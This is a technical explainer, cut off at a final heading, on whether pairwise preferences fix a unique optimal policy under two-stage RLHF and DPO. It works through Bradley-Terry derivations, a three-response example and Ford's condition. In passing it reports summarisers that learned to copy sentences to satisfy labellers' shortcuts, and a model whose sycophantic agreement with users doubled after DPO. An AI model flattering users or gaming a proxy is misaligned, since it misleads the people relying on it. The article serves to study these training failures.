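# Reward modelling and direct preference optimisation: when pairwise preferences determine a unique optimal policy

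## Learning a policy from pairwise choices

Preference learning is the stage of language-model training that uses choices between alternative answers. A person, or a second model standing in for one, reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Training then makes the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

Developers do this in two main ways. Two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (two-stage RLHF) first fits a reward model, a network that gives each answer a numerical score, to the recorded choices. It then trains the language model by trial and error to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model to the choices in one step, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presents DPO as a simpler way to reach the same optimum as two-stage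 RLHF. Whether the two methods share an optimum, and whether that optimum is unique, depends on which answers people compared, what the models can represent and which loss is used.

Both methods are in use today. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes a single pass of DPO over about 18,000 pairs of answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, ends with reinforcement learning against an existing reward model. Earlier models trained with DPO or its variants include Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B, according to Lambert's chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* in an online textbook on RLHF.

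A user gives a language model a prompt, x, and the model returns a response, y. The model generates the response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, called the policy, π(y|x). Preference learning usually starts from a model already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. A frozen copy of this model serves as the reference policy, π_ref, and training penalises the policy for departing from it.

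A labelled pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response apologises and offers a new deadline, while the rejected one advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that both responses in a pair may be wrong, in which case the label records only which was less bad.

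### Why people compare instead of scoring

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips a second or two long. They asked for comparisons mainly because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, even though scores would seem more informative. They also replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, which removed human inconsistency. On the robot tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons still worked much better than one fitted to scores, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither format was consistently better.

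*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Early labellers there also struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number, and on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as numbers. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged aesthetic quality both ways. When they scored items singly, the share of scores at the extremes of the scale ran from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. Rank correlation with the group's consensus was somewhat higher under comparison, ranging from 0.78 to 0.92, than under scoring, where it ranged from 0.71 to 0.87.

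Comparisons are noisy too. When Ziegler and colleagues tried their own task, picking the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% by chance. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) adds that a side-by-side format magnifies small differences of tone or style, and that the resulting choices can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A pairwise choice also omits how strong the preference is. Lambert describes an early eight-point scale on which labellers marked how much better one response was, but training used only which response won.

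### From choices to a policy

Something has to connect scores with choices, and in both methods it is usually the Bradley-Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is

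$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The formula converts a difference in reward into a chance of winning, much as chess does with a difference in Elo points. The logarithm of the odds equals the difference in reward, so equal rewards give even odds. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a labeller perceives each reward with some random error and picks whichever looks larger. The formula holds exactly if the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve.

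For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true rewards are 0, ln 2 and ln 4. B then beats A with odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3, and C beats B with the same probability. The odds multiply, so C beats A with odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 4/5. Setting A's reward to zero is a convention, because adding the same constant to all three rewards would change none of these probabilities.

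Two-stage RLHF starts with a reward model and adjusts it to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_r)\big], \qquad \Delta_r = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

Here 𝒟 is the set of labelled pairs, y_w is the chosen response and y_l is the rejected one. The loss is the average negative log probability that the reward model assigns to the choices people made, so it falls as the model gives those choices higher probability. Suppose labellers compare the three pairs in the example equally often, and the number of comparisons grows without limit, so that the choice frequencies for each pair approach its true preference probabilities. The loss in this limit is called the population loss. It is ln 2, about 0.693, for a reward model that scores all three responses the same. The true rewards give 0.591, the lowest loss any reward function can reach. This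 minimum is above zero because labellers do not always make the same choice when shown the same pair.

With a reward in hand, the second stage looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

This KL-regularised objective trades expected reward against distance from the reference policy. That distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio of new to reference probability over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree. The coefficient β is the penalty per unit of divergence.

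Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve variety in the responses and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. In their style experiments, the penalty was also part of the task, since labellers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The validity of reward models remains a concern. *Rufus-Air* describes Bradley-Terry scores as unbounded and noisy, with a higher score not always meaning a better response.

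In the running example β is 1. The reference policy itself earns an expected reward of 0.49 and pays no penalty. A policy that always answers C earns 1.39 but pays 1.61, which leaves it at −0.22, worse than no training at all. The best available value is 0.64, and exactly one policy attains it:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Probability under the best policy (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
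| A | 0.5 | 0 | 5/19 ≈ 0.26 |
| B | 0.3 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 6/19 ≈ 0.32 |
| C | 0.2 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 8/19 ≈ 0.42 |

So even under perfect training, the worst response keeps about a quarter of the probability because of the value of β. At β = 10 the best policy would barely move, giving C a probability of 0.22, and at β = 0.1 it would produce C more than 99% of the time.

DPO replaces both stages with a single loss on the policy, which Rafailov and colleagues derive from the Bradley-Terry formula and the objective above:

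$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, but it replaces the reward with an implicit reward r̂, which is β times the log-ratio of a response's probability under the policy being trained to its probability under the reference policy. A response whose probability has doubled since the start of training has an implicit reward of β ln 2, and one whose probability is unchanged has an implicit reward of zero. The loss falls as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with their relative probability under the reference policy.

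The implicit rewards depend on how far each response's probability has moved from the reference. A policy that gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 still produces A more often than B. But B has gained on A since the start, so the implicit rewards imply that B should beat A with probability 0.56. This is closer to 2/3 than at the start, so the loss for this pair is lower.

The DPO loss has no explicit penalty, but β has a similar effect. To match the labellers' 2/3 preference for B over A, the ratio of B's probability to A's must double when β is 1 but rise by only 7% when β is 10. Published values of β are not always comparable. *Limite 1B* reports β = 5 but averages the log-ratio over the length of the response instead of summing it, which puts β on a different scale.

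### Three questions inside the word "optimal"

In DPO, the training loss is a function of the policy, and the policy that minimises it depends on the pairs in the dataset and on the policies that the network can represent. Two-stage RLHF has no single loss of this kind. The counterpart to DPO's loss-minimising policy is the one that maximises the KL-regularised objective under the reward learned in the first stage, including any errors in that reward. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a low loss means good prediction of people's choices, but not necessarily good writing.

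The target policy, π\*, maximises the KL-regularised objective under the true reward, which is the reward that generated the choices. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines π\* separately from the policies that RLHF and DPO return, and evaluates both methods by the value their policies achieve under the true reward. The last column of the table shows π\* for the example. Nobody knows π\* for a real model, because nobody knows the true reward.

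A policy can match π\* exactly and still miss the intended target, the behaviour that people wanted. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers on 60,000 comparisons and got what they called "smart copiers", models that copied whole sentences from the article and skipped the preamble. Labellers preferred these summaries even to human-written reference summaries. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, and some labellers apparently checked for it as a quick test of accuracy. The researchers warned that success with the labellers did not show that the labels captured what they themselves cared about.

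*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a case in Olmo 3, an open model trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the rate of sycophantic agreement (siding with the user regardless of the facts) more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed up afterwards. For 125,000 of the DPO pairs, a large model wrote the chosen response and a small model wrote the rejected one. The developers assumed that the large model's response was better, and no one compared the two. Any "true reward" behind such labels therefore reflects the difference between the two models, and only loosely what people want.

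Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that pairwise comparisons don't record how much better one text is than another. Labellers will almost always prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with the mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Because the two choice frequencies are nearly identical, the Bradley-Terry model assigns the two improvements about the same size, although the second matters far more. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm with access only to such choices can always pick the model that its developer would most prefer.

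Their remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay for the better response, and they collected more than 25,000 such judgments. Rewards fitted to these payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than rewards fitted to plain choices. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, because the payment-based rewards were trained and tested on the same kind of number. But the spelling example does not depend on this advantage, and it applies to both two-stage RLHF and DPO.

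### Four positions

The dispute over the two methods is mostly about whether the minimiser of the training loss is the target policy. There are four positions on this question.

1. Both methods share one optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues assume Bradley-Terry preferences and a policy free to take any form, and deny that dropping the reward model changes the optimum.
2. Comparisons leave many optimal policies. This position grants that π\* minimises the loss and denies that it must be the only policy to do so. If nobody ever compares C with A or B, the choices settle the ratio of B to A and leave C's share open.
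3. Limited models drive the two methods apart. Shi and colleagues grant that the methods agree when the reward model can express the true reward and the policy network can express π\*. They deny that the agreement generally survives when either falls short.
4. No reward function fits the preferences. Wills and colleagues study choices that break the Bradley-Terry formula, as when B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. They grant that a larger network can fit scores better and that more data reduces estimation error, but deny that either removes this misfit. There is then no true reward from which to define π\*.

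## The case that both methods share one optimal policy

The argument for a shared optimum takes a few lines of algebra. Rafailov and colleagues write the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective as a function of the reward, then solve for the reward. Substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula eliminates the reward and gives the DPO loss.

### One best policy for each reward

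Fix a prompt x and a reward function r. The objective treats prompts separately, so it is enough to find the best distribution over responses to x. The candidate multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

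Z(x) is the normalising constant. It depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference policy, but not on the policy in training.

To see that no other policy does as well, solve this formula for r and put the result into the objective. For any policy π, the value at x becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \;=\; \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r\big).$$

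The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second subtracts β times the KL divergence of π from π_r. By Gibbs' inequality, this divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π_r is the unique maximiser, and the maximum is β log Z(x).

In the running example with β = 1, the multipliers for A, B and C are 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying the reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by these gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which sum to 1.9. Dividing by 1.9 gives π\* ≈ (0.263, 0.316, 0.421), and the value of this policy is ln 1.9 ≈ 0.642.

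Uniqueness depends on the KL penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without this penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward. If B and C tied for the highest reward, any mixture of the two would be optimal. With any positive β, the only optimal policy would be π_r, which would keep the probabilities of B and C in their reference ratio of 3 to 2.

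Rafailov and colleagues credit this closed form to earlier work on reinforcement learning. It is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ responses of ten tokens. Two-stage RLHF therefore searches for π_r by trial and error instead of computing it.

### From the policy back to the reward

The new step in DPO is to read the closed form in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

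$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

This still contains Z(x). But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both. It cancels, and the odds that people prefer y₁ to y₂ are

$$\frac{p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)}{p(y_2\succ y_1\mid x)} = \left(\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

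People's choice probabilities now depend only on two policies, the known reference policy and the unknown optimal policy π\*. The DPO loss is the average negative log probability of the recorded choices, with π\* replaced by the policy being trained. The constant also cancels under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of more than two responses.

The formula reproduces the example's 4 to 1 odds that labellers prefer C to A. Under π\*, C has 2.105 times its reference probability and A has 0.526 times its own, and the first ratio is four times the second.

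We still need to show that no other policy has an equally low population loss. Let u be the implicit reward of C minus that of A. Since 80% of labels on this pair favour C, the pair's average loss is −0.8 log σ(u) − 0.2 log σ(−u). Its slope, σ(u) − 0.8, is zero only at u = ln 4. The loss curves upward everywhere, so this point is its only minimum. The same reasoning gives a difference in implicit reward of ln 2 for each of the other two pairs.

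One policy meets all three requirements. The ratio of B's probability to A's must be 2 × 0.3/0.5 = 1.2, and the ratio of C's to A's must be 4 × 0.2/0.5 = 1.6. Since the three probabilities sum to one, A's is 1/3.8 ≈ 0.263, and the policy is again (0.263, 0.316, 0.421). Its loss is 0.591, which is also the minimum loss that the true rewards give in the first stage of two-stage RLHF.

### Rewards that differ by a function of the prompt

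There is an apparent loose end. Adding the same number to all three rewards changes no choice probability, so comparisons can never single out one reward function. Rafailov and colleagues handle this by grouping rewards into classes. Two reward functions are equivalent if their difference is some function f(x) of the prompt alone. Two lemmas follow:

- Equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities. The shift f(x) cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, just as Z(x) did.
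- Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. The shift multiplies every term π_ref e^(r/β) by the same factor, e^(f/β), and it multiplies Z(x) by that factor too.

So the part of the reward that comparisons do not determine has no effect on the optimal policy. If the rewards in the example were 3, 3 + ln 2 and 3 + ln 4, Z would grow by a factor of e³ and π\* would not change.

In their main theorem, Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if β and every reference probability are positive, each class of equivalent rewards contains a function of the form β log(π/π_ref). Writing the implicit reward this way therefore excludes no class. Subtracting β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, from any reward in the class gives this function. In the example, this turns the rewards 0, 0.693 and 1.386 into −0.642, 0.051 and 0.744, which are the implicit rewards of π\*.

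*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model* also proves that each class contains only one implicit reward function. If two policies π and π′ had equivalent implicit rewards, then π′ would equal π times e^(f/β) for every response, where f depends only on the prompt. Both policies sum to one over the responses, so the factor must be 1 and the policies must be the same.

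Each class of rewards therefore corresponds to one policy, and each policy that gives every response some probability corresponds to one class. The DPO loss of a policy is the reward-model loss of its implicit reward, so if some reward function fits a dataset best, the optimal policy for that reward minimises the DPO loss on the same dataset. This result requires only that the reward model and the policy can each take any form and that a best fit exists, so it holds even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

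The second lemma concerns which policy is optimal, not how easily training reaches it. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a shift in the reward can make reinforcement learning updates very noisy even when it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Developers using two-stage RLHF often reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline from the reward. DPO needs no baseline, because its implicit reward already includes the normalisation.

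### What the argument needs

For both methods to arrive at the target policy, five conditions have to hold.

1. **Bradley-Terry preferences.** A true reward exists, and people's choice probabilities follow from it by the formula. Without one, π\* has no definition.
2. **Positive reference probabilities.** The implicit reward divides by π_ref, so it is undefined for a response that the reference policy can never produce. Language models give every sequence of tokens some probability, which satisfies the condition formally, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* warns that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated where that probability is tiny.
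3. **Enough compared pairs.** In the example, comparing A with B and B with C is sufficient, since the two ratios fix the third. If C appeared in no comparison, its share would be open.
4. **Models that can express the answer.** The policy network must be able to represent π\*, and in two-stage RLHF the reward model must also be able to represent the true reward, up to a shift.
5. **Unlimited data and exact optimisation.** Training has to find the lowest point of the population loss, and the reinforcement learning in two-stage RLHF has to find the maximiser of its objective. The DPO loss curves upward as a function of implicit-reward differences, but it need not do so as a function of a network's weights.

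Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) state most of these as formal assumptions in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*. They also assume that the parameters lie in a bounded set and that the population loss has a unique minimiser, since with a general network it may have several. Under these assumptions, once the number of labels n is large enough, the DPO policy falls short of π\* on the KL-regularised objective by at most a constant divided by n, with high probability. They also prove a lower bound, averaged over possible true rewards, showing that no method can shrink this gap at a faster rate from the same comparisons.

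So the fifth condition can fail by degrees, and more data brings the policy closer to π\*. But even if all five conditions hold, people may not want π\*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that the derivation cleanly converts pairwise feedback into policy updates but does not make the feedback complete or representative. A stronger objection is that the derivation depends on a further, hidden condition.

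### When the optimum ranks the rejected response higher

The objection comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. For a policy π and a labelled pair, let δ_π be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. It is positive when the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. The closed form implies

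$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

Here y_w is the response that most people prefer, so the last term is positive. But if the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough, the sum can still be negative. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO's derivation silently assumes this never happens. Their theorem states that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if

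$$\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} > -\,\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta} \quad\text{for every pair in the data.}$$

They argue that when the condition fails, RLHF still converges to π\*, but DPO instead maximises the chosen response's advantage over the reference policy.

The running example breaks the condition at β = 2. The multipliers shrink to 1, √2 and 2, and π\* becomes (0.378, 0.320, 0.302). This policy gives A more probability than B, and B more than C, which is the reverse of what people prefer:

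| Pair, chosen response first | δ under the reference policy | Reward gap divided by β | δ under π\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | −0.916 | 0.693 | −0.223 |
| B over A | −0.511 | 0.347 | −0.164 |
| C over B | −0.405 | 0.347 | −0.059 |

Contrary to the theorem, DPO's population loss still has its minimum at the reward-modelling optimum. The required gap in implicit reward between C and A is still ln 4. With β = 2, the ratio of C's probability to A's must therefore be √4 = 2 times the reference ratio of 0.4, which is 0.8. The ratio of B's to A's must be √2 × 0.6 ≈ 0.849. The policy with those ratios is (0.378, 0.320, 0.302), which ranks the responses the wrong way round. Its loss is 0.591, the lowest any policy can reach.

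Yang and colleagues concede in their appendices that the substitution behind DPO is valid whatever the sign of δ, and that the optimal RLHF policy also prefers the rejected response in these cases. Their remaining argument is a proof that π\* no longer minimises the DPO loss. They take a pair that violates the condition, shift some probability from the rejected response to the chosen one, and show that the loss falls.

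The loss falls only because the calculation includes the labels that favour the winning response and leaves out those that favour the other. If the shift makes C and A equally probable in the example, the policy predicts that C beats A 86% of the time instead of 80%. The loss then drops from 0.223 to 0.148 for labels that favour C, but rises from 1.609 to 1.981 for the one label in five that favours A. The average loss rises from 0.500 to 0.515, so the shift makes the fit worse.

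The proof's calculation also does not use the violated condition. The same shift would appear to lower the loss at β = 1, where all three pairs satisfy the condition and the two methods agree according to the theorem. The half of the proof that establishes agreement uses Bradley-Terry probabilities, under which either response can win, while the half that establishes disagreement uses data in which the better response always wins. The "only if" part of the theorem is therefore false for the population loss.

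A related claim is that DPO gets stuck. Yang and colleagues define an undesirable region of policies that have improved on the reference policy for some pair but still favour the rejected response, and they correctly show that the DPO gradient weakens as a policy moves through this region. At β = 2, however, the target policy π\* is itself in the region. At π\*, each label for C pushes the policy towards C with a weight of 0.2, and each label for A pushes it towards A with a weight of 0.8. Labels for C are four times as common, so the two effects cancel and training correctly stops at π\*.

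The part of the objection that still holds is a criticism of the objective both methods share. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) had already treated it that way. It computes the ranking accuracy of the policy that perfect training would produce under either method, meaning the share of pairs on which that policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. This ideal accuracy depends on the reference policy, β and the proportion of raters who preferred each response. It is below 100% for real models and datasets, and the accuracy of models that developers had actually tuned was far lower still. In the example, the ideal policy ranks all three pairs correctly at β = 1 and none at β = 2. A developer who wants all three ranked correctly can set β to any value below about 1.36.

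For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues find that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition. The reward contributed an average of 0.20 to δ, far less than the standard deviation of δ under the reference policy, which was 46.69. Taken literally, 0.20 implies an average reward gap of 0.02, at which people would prefer the chosen response only 50.5% of the time. But even a gap of 1, at which people would prefer it 73% of the time, would add just 10 to δ, so the reward scale is not the main reason for the high count.

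A more likely reason is that the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a long response usually has a lower probability than a short one, however good it is. A model may give each of a billion good long answers less probability than one curt answer and still produce a good long answer almost every time. The 45.5% figure is therefore weak evidence that the optimal policy would behave badly. The ranking matters more in cases like the example, where A, B and C are the only possible responses.

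### Finite data and one label per pair

The objection is stronger for the datasets that developers use, where each pair typically has a single label. If C beat A in their only comparison, the loss for that pair is −log σ(u), which keeps falling as u grows and has no minimum. Without other constraints, DPO would drive the ratio of C's probability to A's towards infinity, whatever β is. Yang and colleagues make this point in their appendix and contrast this unbounded ratio with the finite one under π\*.

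That comparison gives RLHF the true reward and DPO only the labels, but two-stage RLHF does not have access to the true reward either. Its reward model minimises the same logistic loss on the same label as DPO. If the models can take any form, its estimate of the reward gap between C and A therefore also grows without limit, and the policy that is optimal for that estimate moves towards C as DPO's policy does.

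Suppose each of the three pairs in the example receives one label. In 37 cases out of 45, the labels put the responses in a strict order, and both methods approach a policy that always gives the top response. In the remaining 8 cases, the labels form a cycle. The best fit gives all three responses equal rewards, so both methods return the reference policy unchanged. Neither method reaches π\* with any dataset of this size.

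Real training rarely goes to either extreme. A network shares its weights across prompts, so labels on many similar pairs partly average out, and training usually stops long before any ratio becomes infinite. The bounded parameters in the analysis by Han and colleagues have a similar effect, and their guarantee applies only with a large number of labels. But when limits like these determine where training stops, the algebra no longer guarantees that the two methods reach the same policy.

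### Adding a constraint on the ranking

Yang and colleagues propose to change the objective so that its optimum ranks the chosen response higher. Their method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a third term to the KL-regularised objective: a coefficient γ times the average of δ_π over the labelled pairs. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with a margin subtracted:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\delta_{\pi}-\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}) - m\big)\Big], \qquad m = \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

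An exact derivation would use the optimal policy's probabilities in the margin. Yang and colleagues use the reference policy's instead, so that the margin stays fixed during training. At γ = 0 the loss is ordinary DPO. For any larger γ the method has a different target policy from π\*, so it replaces the target that reward modelling and DPO share rather than fixing a failure of their equivalence.

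They prove that, above a certain threshold for γ, the optimal policy ranks the chosen response higher on every pair. This guarantee has the same weakness as the theorem. Suppose labellers compare only A and C, with β = 2. Setting γ to the threshold, about 0.064, should then make the two responses equally probable. But the loss applies the margin in favour of whichever response wins each comparison, and A wins one in five. Minimising the population loss therefore raises C's probability from 0.8 to only 0.93 times A's.

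The margin formula is also hard to use for long text. If a response has 100 tokens, each with probability one half, then 1/π_ref is about 10³⁰, and no ordinary value of γ would make the margin usable. Yang and colleagues describe using one constant margin for all pairs as the most practical version.

In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO did somewhat better than DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against a baseline, CPO's win rate, corrected for answer length, was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, CPO's win rate was 32.6% and DPO's was 28.9%.

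A second experiment damaged the reference policy on purpose. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the rejected responses from part of the dataset, then ran both methods on the rest. A newer judge scored these runs, so the win rates are not comparable with the earlier ones:

| Share of data used to damage the reference | Pairs violating the condition | DPO win rate, length-corrected | CPO win rate, length-corrected |
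|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO recovers much better from a bad starting point, which is a practical reason to consider it. The experiment does not test the equivalence claim, because it includes no model trained by two-stage RLHF. It is also unclear whether negative values of δ_ref explain the advantage. Yang and colleagues ran ordinary DPO from the undamaged model with every negative δ_ref replaced by zero, and its win rate was 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same judge.

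Yang and colleagues also derive a stricter variant, E-CPOC, which requires δ_π to exceed a set minimum on every pair and needs no reward model. They call it equivalent to RLHF with that constraint, but they prove only that its optimal δ is at least as large as the constrained optimum's. The two optima can differ considerably. For the pair A and C in the example, with β = 2 and a minimum of 0.1, their formulas make C about 1.1 times as probable as A under the constrained optimum and about 2.2 times as probable under the E-CPOC optimum. They have not yet tested this variant on a language model.

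## The case that comparisons leave many optimal policies

The algebra behind DPO shows that π\* minimises the population loss but does not rule out other minimisers. The running example has only one minimiser because labellers compare all three pairs. A real prompt has an enormous number of possible responses, and labellers often compare just two of them. Training with DPO on their choices amounts to fitting a Bradley-Terry model. Statisticians worked out when such a fit is unique long before anyone trained a language model on preferences.

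### Three sources of ambiguity

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the choice probabilities nor the optimal policy. Statisticians fix the constant with a convention, such as setting one reward to zero or making the rewards sum to zero. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, recommend the sum-to-zero convention because it minimises the total variance of the estimates.

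The ambiguity matters more when labellers never compare some group of responses with the rest. Suppose they compare A with B, and C with a fourth response D, but neither A nor B with C or D. Raising the rewards of C and D by the same amount changes no prediction about the pairs the labellers saw, but it makes the optimal policy give C and D more probability. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that no amount of data of this kind can rank a response in one group against one in the other.

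One-sided results cause a different problem. If B wins every comparison with A, no finite reward function fits best, as with a single label. The same is true when one group of responses wins every comparison with another group.

Zeng and colleagues say that the best-fitting reward function becomes unique once the reward of one reference response is known. Knowing that reward settles only the constant that could be added to every response's reward. If nobody compares C with A or B, knowing A's reward does not help to find C's.

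### Ford's condition

In 1957 L. R. Ford gave a condition that covers both serious cases. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) states it in terms of sports teams. Finite estimates exist if and only if no one can divide the teams into two groups such that one group won every game between them. A division also counts if the two groups never played each other. Equivalently, the comparison graph must be strongly connected, meaning that every response can be reached from every other by following arrows from winners to losers. When the condition holds, the estimates are also unique, apart from the added constant.

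To see why the condition is necessary, suppose there is a division that it forbids, and add t to every reward in the winning group. This does not change how well comparisons within each group fit. If there are no comparisons between the groups, the loss does not depend on t, so there are many minimisers or none. If there are comparisons between the groups, each fits better as t grows, so there is no finite minimiser.

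The condition is also sufficient. Suppose the graph is strongly connected, and the rewards change steadily in any direction that does not move them all equally. Some response outside the set whose rewards rise fastest must have beaten one inside it. In that comparison, the loser's reward rises faster than the winner's, so the term −log σ(r_w − r_l) eventually grows in proportion to the distance moved. The other terms cannot offset this growth, because they are all positive. The loss therefore goes to infinity in every such direction, so it has a minimum at finite rewards. This minimum is unique up to a constant added to every reward, because every such direction also changes the gap between some compared pair, and the loss is strictly convex in that gap.

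When the condition fails, the data may still determine part of the answer. Butler and Whelan sort pairs by the paths between them in the graph:

- With paths in both directions, the fitted probability that one item beats the other lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- With a path in one direction only, the fitted probability is 1 for the item at the start of the path.
- With no path in either direction, the probability is arbitrary, and every value from 0 to 1 fits equally well.

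Suppose A and B have each beaten the other once, and C has lost its only comparison, to A. The fit then gives B a 100% chance of beating C, although no one has compared the two.

More labels make one-sided results less likely. In the running example, with one label on each of the three pairs, the graph is strongly connected only 18% of the time. This rises to 73% with three labels per pair and 99.6% with ten. Bong and Rinaldo prove that, for any pattern of comparisons that is informative enough, the graph fails to be strongly connected with probability at most 2/√d, where d is the number of items. This bound is useful only when d is large.

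With unlimited labels and finite true rewards, each response in a compared pair wins some of the time. Ford's condition then requires only a chain of comparisons between any two responses. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, note that the estimates converge to the true rewards if such chains exist and the number of labels on every compared pair keeps growing. Similarly, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO's population loss has exactly one minimiser if the reference policy and the distribution used to sample training responses both give every response some probability.

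Preference datasets for language models are far from either ideal. A prompt with one labelled pair of responses has a comparison graph with a single arrow. Ford's condition fails even for that pair, and every other response is isolated.

### When labellers compare only A and B

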